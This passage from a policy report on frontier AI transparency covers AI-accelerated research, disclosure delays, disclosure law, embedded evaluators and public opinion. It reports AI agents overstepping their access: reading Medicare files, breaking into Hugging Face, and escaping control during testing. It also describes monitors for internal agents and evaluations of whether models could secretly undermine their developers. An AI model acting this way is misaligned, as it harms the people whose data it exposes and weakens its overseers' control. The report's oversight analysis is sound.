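The rise from under 1% in February to 26% in August is more convincing than the 26% figure itself. If Anthropic rated both months in the same way, an overly generous rater would have inflated both figures, so the rise would be hard to explain by bias alone. Outsiders could test for such bias by having people rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the model's answers. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor its key metrics.

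Even if Claude does lead 26% of the work, that figure would not tell the public how fast AI is improving. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic still did not think AI had doubled its pace. Claude could lead a quarter of the work without doubling that pace.

Suppose a project used to take people 100 hours. Claude now leads work that used to take 26 of those hours, and supervising it takes people a tenth as long. Claude collaborates on work that took another 64 hours and does none of the work that took the remaining 10.

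| Effect of collaboration | Hours people now spend | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Saves no time | 10 + 64 + 2.6 = 76.6 | 1.3 times |
| Halves the time | 10 + 32 + 2.6 = 44.6 | 2.2 times |

Claude leads 26% of the work in both cases, but the speedup depends mainly on the work it doesn't lead. Progress may speed up by less than either figure because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run.

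METR's November report made it harder to defend Anthropic's claim that AI had not doubled the company's pace of progress. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, its models had improved nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as before (1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level (80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7). Anthropic could therefore still have been right, but METR was very unsure of the 80% figure.

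Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing in a post quoted by thezvi that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". She based this on her reading of the report and of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling severe risks. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic promised on November 5 to publish the company's own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against that policy.

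In May, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had made a related criticism, that Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. That now looks like a good criticism, since the pace nearly doubled while no measured part of the research was fully automated. The review also accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to its report, so outside criticism seems to have had some effect.

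Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure. In informal Slack polls, people who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a company speeds up less than the people in it do. Anthropic could have truthfully told the public that it merged 8 times as much code, that its staff felt 12 times as productive, or that its models were improving 1.9 times as fast, though only the last figure comes close to measuring what voters would want to know.

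In the same September post, Anthropic voluntarily published some safety figures. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in August. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people looked at about 50 of them. Anthropic also reported that 6% of its computing power for AI research went to safety work, but it based that figure on a single week in July. This measure would be more useful if someone outside the company chose the week.

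### How long did the public wait to hear about incidents?

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all took months to disclose some incidents in which their AI systems had accessed systems they shouldn't have. On June 18, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10.

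| Incident | When it happened | Disclosure | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent reaches Medicare files | June 18 | OpenAI tells the Australian government on September 10 | 84 days |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | OpenAI announces it on July 21 | 8 to 10 days |
| Anthropic's models enter outside organizations' systems | From April | Anthropic announces it on July 30 | About 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
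| Google's incidents | May | Google confirms them in September | About 3 to 5 months |

OpenAI took at least 44 of the 84 days, and possibly as many as 74, to learn of the incident, and then another 10 to 40 days to tell the Australian government. Most of the delay was therefore due to poor detection, which a promise to disclose incidents promptly would not have fixed. But the second delay was OpenAI's choice, and during it Australian officials could do nothing to protect the people whose records were involved.

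OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident much faster. It shut down part of its training infrastructure on July 20, when it discovered what its agents had done, and announced the incident the next day, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). But Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in on July 16, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its involvement quiet for long. The Medicare case is probably a better test of what a developer does when nobody outside the company knows about an incident.

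Anthropic's and Google's delays are harder to judge without knowing when each company discovered the incidents. Anthropic's disclosure on July 30 covered breaches during tests that went back to April. That was quick if Anthropic discovered all of them in late July, but not if it had known since April. Google's confirmation in September raises the same question about events in May. Developers should therefore publish the dates when each incident happened, when they discovered it, and when they told the people affected.

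Developers have also publicly described only some of the incidents they know about. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), he alleges in his complaint that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were OpenAI's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and many may have been trivial. No court has ruled on the allegations. But the public learned the number from a prosecutor, a month after his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena.

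### Reasons to overstate, understate or delay

Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that Anthropic published its June warning about AI that builds itself days after filing confidentially to go public. Critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing", or promoting its products by making them sound frighteningly good, and the planned share sale makes that charge somewhat more plausible. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* also reported doubts about the warning.

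METR later estimated 1.9, higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card, because it included models that Anthropic had not released. This suggests that Anthropic's figure was, if anything, too low. A company trying to impress investors would be unlikely to leave out its best results. This doesn't settle the matter, since METR relied on Anthropic's data and on an index of tasks that are easy to grade, which may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

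OpenAI's statements don't all fit a sales pitch either. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a post at about the same time as the research report. He warned that faster progress was creating new dangers, and called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

Developers also have reasons to understate their progress. If Anthropic announced that it had crossed its own threshold, people would expect it to act. Regulators may also use a company's admissions against it. In October, OpenAI reported a failure in how it monitored its internal agents, and a month later it published research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta cited both against OpenAI in his complaint. He also accused the company of not being transparent. OpenAI's spokesperson,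 Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major lab had identified. If prosecutors punish companies mainly for what they disclose, the companies will disclose less. One remedy is to punish companies much more for hiding an incident than for having one.

A company may also delay bad news until after a launch or a share sale. Anthropic planned a share sale for November, potentially the largest ever, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. A listing could improve disclosure, because American securities law makes companies liable for misleading investors. But that law protects investors, and an incident can matter a great deal to an Australian patient whose records an agent has read while being too small to affect the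 share price.

Developers can reply, as Anthropic did when it founded its Institute, that only they have the information, so the public can get it only from them. This is a good reason to welcome what the companies publish, even when it flatters them, but also to require them to publish it, because a company that volunteers information can stop when the news gets worse.

### What does the law require?

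The transparency rules that Anthropic first supported would have made safety frameworks and system cards compulsory. The company argued in *The need for transparency in frontier AI* that these documents would help policymakers decide whether further regulation was needed. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since made some disclosure mandatory, but much of the most useful information goes only to officials.

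| Law | In force from | What the public gets | What only regulators get |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | The developer's safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Reports of critical safety incidents, and summaries of the risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | The developer's safety framework | Incident reports, due within 72 hours |
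| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 | A summary of the training data, and shortened safety documents where necessary | Full safety frameworks, reports on each model, and reports of serious incidents |

SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold. Both therefore cover the leading American labs but not small startups. OpenAI backs an Illinois measure, SB 315.

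The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", and EU law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has it. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that didn't sign must still follow the rules and show in another way that they do.

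The Medicare incident shows how much these laws leave out. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The statute defines such incidents narrowly. They include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that reads health records without hurting anyone probably doesn't qualify.

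The EU's Code covers more, and gives signatories five days to tell the EU's AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. None of these three laws clearly requires a developer to tell the organization whose files its agent has opened. Australia could therefore have been the last to know even if OpenAI had met every deadline.

These deadlines also start only when the developer becomes aware of an incident. OpenAI would have told Australia about the Medicare incident within SB 53's 15 days if it had discovered it on August 31, but 25 days late if it had discovered it on August 1. In either case, more than six weeks had passed before the discovery. A law that rewarded good monitoring, or penalized a company for missing what a careful one would have caught, would address this longer part of the delay.

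Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public-records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary that doesn't name the companies. Some of this secrecy is useful, since companies may report more frankly in private. But voters can't use the summary to judge a particular developer, and it may come out long after the decisions it should have informed.

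None of the three laws requires developers to publish how fast their AI is improving or how far it automates their research. SB 53 comes closest, since it requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, but the public doesn't see them. Signatories of the EU's Code also have to estimate when they will have a model that reaches the next level of risk, and give the full version of that estimate to the AI Office. So officials in Sacramento and Brussels may learn things about how frontier AI is progressing that voters don't. OpenAI has said that the law should require every lab to disclose this progress. For now, Anthropic's index and OpenAI's report are voluntary.

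SB 53's penalties are also small for companies of this size. The law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Anthropic was worth $965 billion in June, according to Bloomberg. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which is a far stronger deterrent.

Bonta's suit relies on older, broader laws. He accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, which in California covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and of creating a public nuisance. He is asking for $2,500 from each defendant per violation, and for OpenAI to give up any profits it made through misconduct. He also wants a court to order the company to change how it operates. If he wins, that order could matter more than the money, because it would bind OpenAI in a way that its own safety framework does not.

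### Letting outsiders in

On September 12, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would embed independent evaluators inside the company, with access similar to an employee's. Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies also agreed to outside assessments in the voluntary White House accord later that month. Embedding evaluators is a good idea because they can see how staff trained a model, what went wrong and what staff decided to ignore, as well as how the finished model behaves.

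Reuters reported in October that, while negotiating the terms, both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared the findings would leak trade secrets. Anthropic later became more open, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On October 15, it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same systems as its own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. This arrangement is separate from METR's study of research speed, which began earlier.

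OpenAI announced its program on November 16, the day California sued it. It signed agreements with four organizations, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR is to study alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research is to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce is to look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire is to examine what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

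OpenAI has carefully limited Apollo's access under their agreement. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months. OpenAI selects the staff they may talk to, and if anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. "Nobody has access to internal Slack," said Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She argued that conversations with employees matter because they show evaluators what they have missed. Anthropic, by contrast, lets its staff share almost everything with METR, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

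Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Transluce, too, has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. thezvi thinks OpenAI chose good partners and deserves some credit for acting voluntarily, but has not met Altman's commitment. That seems right, because being allowed to talk only to approved staff is not employee-level access.

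The evaluators' rights to publish vary as much as their access:

| | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Whether models could subvert safeguards |
| Can the company block publication? | No | Yes | Not simply because a finding is unfavorable |
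| What can the company remove? | Narrowly defined categories of information | Anything, in effect, because it has to approve the text | Confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions |
| What can the evaluator tell readers about the gaps? | It can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the content | Only what Anthropic approves | How the redactions affect its conclusions |

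SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers that Anthropic is creating for evaluators. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights after its review.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. This rule protects OpenAI from rumors, but it also lets the company keep an employee's account out of the report by refusing to confirm it. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI refuses, which is a useful safeguard because readers could learn something from repeated refusals.

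Employees also have to feel safe talking to evaluators. OpenAI fired three employees in October for violating its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which reprints a CNBC report. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed the two men's account, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Even a fair dismissal could discourage staff from talking to evaluators if they aren't sure what they are allowed to say.

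The evaluators also have far less capacity than the companies they examine. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit spent a total of six days on site at OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a person's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

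More money would help, but it matters who provides it. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its risk assessments. However, METR's *Featured Research* discloses that companies give it access to their models and free tokens (units of model use), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Anthropic expects other nonprofits to bring their own funding too. This keeps them from depending on the company's fees, but it also means that how much they can inspect depends on how much donors give rather than on how serious the risk is.

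Anthropic took a different approach with the first embedded evaluator it named, the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess, a standard Accenture does not meet. Its staff may do excellent work, but a critical report could cost the firm far more in lost business than the fee for the evaluation.

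Financial auditors have a similar conflict of interest because the companies they audit pay them, but the law requires those audits and public bodies regulate the auditors. Bank supervisors avoid this conflict by charging banks a compulsory fee and choosing the examiners themselves. Lawmakers could do the same for AI by charging developers in proportion to the computing power they use and having a public agency assign the evaluators. For now, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and can dismiss them.

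## What does the public know and want, and does using AI inform it?

Most Americans want outside oversight of AI companies. In Verasight's July 2026 survey of 1,690 people, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% of adults supported requiring developers to publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems, and the same share supported independent review before release. Four in five would let the federal government block a risky system. Only 9% thought rules drafted by the industry would be meant mainly to protect the public.

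People can hold these views without knowing much about frontier AI. OpenAI expects the public to learn about it partly by using its products, so it matters whether using them informs people.

### What people tell pollsters

Anthropic (2026) commissioned the Anthropic Public Record, a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over. YouGov recruited respondents from its online panel, questioned them between November 1 and December 11, 2025, and weighted the answers to match the population. The survey found that 71% thought the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts.

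Far more people want the government involved than trust it to decide. They may want a check on the companies without wanting officials to make every decision. Asked to pick the three measures that would best ensure AI serves humanity, 47% chose making companies legally liable for harm and 44% chose putting safety before growth. Next were independent watchdogs with real power, at 29%, and slowing development for safety, at 27%.

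The 71% figure probably overstates how firmly people support regulation, because "involved" can mean very little. Anthropic also asked about eight specific areas, and a majority wanted the government to play more than a minimal role in only two, privacy and child safety.

Some suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic chose the questions and used the answers to promote its own policy proposals. But Anthropic also publicized the 15% figure, which is hardly flattering, and an independent poll found much the same. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reported that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A more serious limitation is that Anthropic's margin of error, ±0.6 percentage points, covers only random sampling error. Even a huge sample doesn't correct for any differences between people who join online panels and people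 who don't.

YouGov finished its interviews before the incidents of 2026. By that autumn, several pollsters were asking about the pace of AI. The Associated Press-NORC Center asked whether AI was developing too fast (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Quinnipiac gave respondents four options for what companies should do. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll that asked about a pause and also found that 57% wanted immediate federal regulation. Data for Progress, a progressive firm, described a bill for an AI pause to more than 1,300 likely voters (Common Dreams, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*).

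| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | The speed of AI development | 64% said "too fast" |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Which of four paces companies should adopt | 30% chose stopping work on powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down |
| Wall Street Journal, cited by Austin | A pause in AI development and data center construction, to put safeguards in place | 63% in favor |
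| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | A bill to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently | 68% in favor |
| Anthropic | The three best ways to make AI serve humanity | 27% included slowing development |

A campaigner could use this table to claim that about a quarter of Americans want AI to slow down, or that about three-quarters do. Anthropic's 27% is low because respondents had only three choices, and someone who put liability first might still welcome a slowdown. The two questions about a pause each combined two proposals. If the Journal worded its question as Austin describes, some people may have said yes because they didn't want a data center nearby. 61% of Americans oppose new data centers in their area, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026).

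Still, the polls point in the same direction. In Quinnipiac's survey, only 14% wanted companies to keep their current pace and 5% wanted them to speed up, according to elbalad.news' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Quinnipiac also found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans think their country has to develop AI to compete, and to do it faster than China.

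People in Britain also want regulators to have power over AI. *How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute, 2025) surveyed 3,513 people there and found that 72% would be more comfortable with AI if laws and regulations governed it, and 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of a seriously harmful product. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 70% thought AI needed regulation, but that people in emerging economies trusted AI considerably more than people in rich ones did. An American majority for slowing down may therefore not hold worldwide, which matters if everyone affected by AGI should have a say.

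### What does the public know?

Almost all Americans have heard of AI, but most feel they have little control over it. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults from June 2025. Pew recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random, which makes it more reliable than a panel people choose to join. In the survey, 47% had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022. Some 57% felt they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, and 61% wanted more control.

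Pew asked people about AI in their own lives. Someone who wants to turn off an AI feature on their phone would count among the 61%, even if they had no interest in who approves the next training run.

People can also hear a lot about AI without knowing much about it. For *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (2023), Pew asked 11,004 adults six multiple-choice questions about where ordinary products use AI. For email, for example, the right answer was the spam filter. Only 30% answered all six correctly, and about as many got two or fewer right. In the British survey, most people knew that AI was used in driverless cars and facial recognition, but only 18% knew that it was used to assess eligibility for welfare benefits.

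Neither survey tested whether people know enough to debate frontier AI. Questions could cover whether developers have more capable models than the ones they sell, how much AI research AI systems already do, and whether a developer has to tell an organization when an agent has opened the organization's files. Most people would probably do badly, given that even technology reporters compared the wrong pair of scores when GPT-6 Astra came out. People can object to companies deciding alone without knowing these things, but they need that knowledge for harder questions, such as which threshold should stop a training run.

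### What a poll can't measure

Many people will give an opinion on something they have never thought about. In the 1970s George Bishop and colleagues asked people in Cincinnati whether to repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law the researchers had made up. About a third gave an opinion.

Some opinions about AI policy may have little more thought behind them than opinions about fictitious policies. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and only 1% weren't sure, but 33% weren't sure whether Washington or the states should take the lead. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found that registered voters in December 2025 split almost evenly between the tech industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%) as the best overseer of AI. That 28% is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's survey from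 almost the same time, in which 15% trusted AI companies. The pollsters asked different questions of different groups, but people with settled views on who should regulate AI would probably have answered more consistently.

Polls are also poor at measuring trade-offs, because respondents can agree with a statement without giving anything up. In Quinnipiac's survey, 81% said safety should take priority over staying ahead in innovation, and 69% said it was important to keep competing with China, according to elbalad.news. At least half of the respondents must have said both. The two views can be consistent, but a government may have to choose between them. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards mentioned a drawback but didn't say how large it would be. Nearly half of Americans put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI, and some of the 86% might change their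 minds if slowing AI delayed a cure by ten years rather than ten weeks.

Pollsters can learn a little more about what people want by making them choose between specific policies. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, did this in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and found that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative it offered. That result may depend on how the group wrote the alternatives, since an opponent of regulation might have made them more attractive.

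The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed the same 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. Opposition to local data centers rose 12 points, while views of AI as a whole hardly changed. But nobody controlled what people heard between the interviews, so the change doesn't show what they would think if they were better informed.

A deliberative poll, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, is meant to measure exactly that:

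1. Researchers poll a random sample of the public and invite them to an event, usually lasting a weekend.
2. Participants read a briefing that advocates on different sides have checked for balance.
3. They discuss the issues in small moderated groups and put questions to experts who disagree with one another.
4. Researchers ask the original questions again, and compare the changes with those in a control group that didn't attend.

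People sometimes change their minds a great deal. In September 2019 more than 500 American voters met near Dallas for a deliberative poll called America in One Room. Support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 66% to 34% among Republicans, and support for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell from 62% to 21% among Democrats. People had argued about refugees for years and opinions still moved that far in a weekend, so opinions on AI thresholds could probably move further.

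Deliberative polls may attract unusually open-minded people, because participants give up a weekend to discuss policy, and whoever writes the briefing has a lot of influence. The result is a prediction of what the public would think under better conditions, and a politician who follows it still faces voters who didn't take part. The Program for Public Consultation (2026) at the University of Maryland usually shows people a short briefing and arguments on both sides online, then asks what they would do. This is cheaper and lets far more people take part, but they don't have to answer each other's objections.

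### Does using AI teach people where it is heading?

Altman calls iterative deployment one of the most important things OpenAI has figured out. In April he wrote that people have to understand and absorb each new level of AI as it arrives. If he is right, releasing products partly serves the purpose of an informed public debate.

Releases do get attention. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI nearly doubled in the years after ChatGPT appeared, and among those under 30 it rose from 33% to 62%. The share of American adults who had used at least one major AI tool also rose, from 50% in November 2024 to 72% by 2026, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*.

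It is unclear whether using AI helps people understand it better. In the Public Record, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about AI causing job losses, compared with 70% of people who didn't use it at all. Anthropic suggests that experience may build skills or reveal AI's limitations. Both explanations are plausible, but people choose whether to use AI, so the gap could exist even if using it taught them nothing.

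Anthropic found that 54% of daily AI users worry about jobs, compared with 70% of non-users. This gap could arise even if using AI never changes anyone's mind. Suppose that 45% of optimists and 75% of pessimists worry about jobs, and that optimists are keener to try new technology, so they make up 70% of daily users but only one in six non-users. Then 54% of daily users would worry (0.7 × 45% + 0.3 × 75%), as would 70% of non-users (1/6 × 45% + 5/6 × 75%).

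The example is hypothetical, but there is some evidence for the mechanism. Anthropic found that nearly two-thirds of "integrated users", the 6% of Americans who use AI every day both at work and at home, describe themselves as early adopters of technology, compared with 30% of the public. Trust could also lead to use, since people who distrust a product have a reason to avoid it. Gallup found in 2025 that 46% of AI users trusted AI at least somewhat to make fair decisions, compared with 31% of all adults.

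Some differences between users and non-users could make users look calmer, but education probably has the opposite effect. The heaviest users are more educated than average, and people with postgraduate degrees worry more about job losses than people who left school at 18. Among people with the same education, the gap might be wider than 16 points. Researchers would still have to account for personality, occupation and everything else that leads people to use AI.

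Americans have cooled towards AI as its use has spread, which also makes it hard to believe that using AI simply reassures people. Gallup (2026) found that young adults cooled the most in 2026, and they are also among the heaviest users. In October, 65% of Americans under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Young people may have learned something worrying from using AI, or they may be worried about finding their first job.

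Using AI doesn't seem to make people want less regulation. Among integrated users, 74% want the government involved in AI, compared with 71% of all Americans, although integrated users are much less likely to want development slowed or stopped. This comparison has the same self-selection problem, but developers can't easily argue that people support regulation only because they have never tried AI.

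All these figures measure attitudes, and people can feel calmer about AI without understanding it better. A user who stops worrying after a chatbot makes a mess of a spreadsheet may be right about that chatbot's limits but wrong to assume the next one will share them. Researchers could test Altman's claim properly by giving a randomly chosen half of a group of non-users free access to AI, then quizzing everyone six months later on what AI can do and how quickly it is changing.

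We would learn little about unreleased models even from a good result, including the three that showed how much Anthropic's progress had sped up by October 2026. Most people also don't use chatbots for the tasks most relevant to catastrophic risk. Somebody who uses AI to plan meals may not notice a difference when a new model is far better at hacking or AI research. If they tried to test its hacking skills, the public version might refuse.

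Iterative deployment is more convincing as a way to educate institutions. Banks, schools and security researchers can study a new model systematically, publish what they learn, and fix some weaknesses before a stronger model arrives. The rest of the public would then learn from reports of other people's experience, much as people learn about aircraft safety without flying planes themselves.

### Learning about AI from AI

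People can also ask a chatbot about AI, and it can patiently explain a system card in almost any language, which few experts would do for free. Americans are still wary of using AI to learn about politics. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that about 21% used or planned to use it for information about a candidate or ballot issue before the 2026 midterms. But that is tens of millions of people, and AI can be very persuasive.

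In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations are especially strong evidence of persuasion because people are less likely to give away money out of politeness than to tell a researcher they agree.

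In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well 19 language models could persuade nearly 77,000 people in Britain on 707 political issues. The models were most persuasive when they packed their replies with factual claims, but the training and prompting methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. A person could therefore come away with a changed opinion, feeling better informed while knowing less.

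The same ability can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then had them discuss it with a language model that argued against it. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

In these experiments the researchers told the model what to argue for, but when someone asks ChatGPT whether Congress should regulate OpenAI, OpenAI has trained the model and written its standing instructions. The answer could sway that person without being false, for example by giving five sentences to the case against regulation and one to the case for it. Outside researchers could check for this by asking each company's models hundreds of questions about AI policy and having people on both sides of the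 debate rate the answers. Comparing the companies' models with each other wouldn't be enough, because they could all share a bias that suits every developer.

AI can also help people deliberate with one another. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several statements that the group might accept, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system selects the statement that ranks best overall in these predictions. Members then criticize the statement, and the system revises it.

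In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. That is a fairly small advantage in quality, but the machine can mediate for thousands of groups at once. It looks for agreement and doesn't check facts. If everyone in a group wrongly believed that developers had released all their best models, it could produce a well-written statement that repeats the error.

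Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, uses software in a more limited role. An automated moderator on its video platform manages the queue of speakers and encourages quiet people to join in. This seems safer for debates about AI policy, because software that only runs the meeting has fewer chances to steer the conclusions. It could also make deliberative polls much cheaper by replacing hundreds of trained moderators. Participants would still need an accurate briefing, and facts about unreleased models would have to come from the developers or from someone with the power to inspect the models.

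## Have developers let the public decide anything?

Since 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each asked members of the public how AI should behave. They have sometimes made changes as a result, but none promised to do what the public said.

### OpenAI's grants

In May 2023 OpenAI announced its Democratic Inputs to AI program. Nearly 1,000 applicants sought funding, and ten teams received $100,000 each to design and test democratic ways of deciding the rules for AI, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR* describes the teams' projects, which included tools for deliberating by video and platforms for crowds to audit AI models.

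The teams found that public opinion on AI could change from one day to the next. They also struggled to reach people with limited access to digital technology, so their results often leaned towards people who were already optimistic about AI, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Believes the Public Should Have A Say*. A company that consults people only once may therefore follow a view that most people never held or no longer hold.

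Malay Mail (2024) reported that OpenAI had ended the program by January 2024, when it formed a "Collective Alignment" team to continue the work. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes citizen deliberation, complains that OpenAI in effect asked how systems like its own could improve democracy, when it should have asked how to develop those systems democratically. The complaint is fair, because the grants paid for methods, and OpenAI would not have had to hold an assembly even if a team had designed an excellent one.

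### A constitution from 1,000 Americans

Anthropic has trained a model on principles that members of the public helped write. It was already training Claude partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that its employees had compiled from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 2023 Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to help write a different one. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process.

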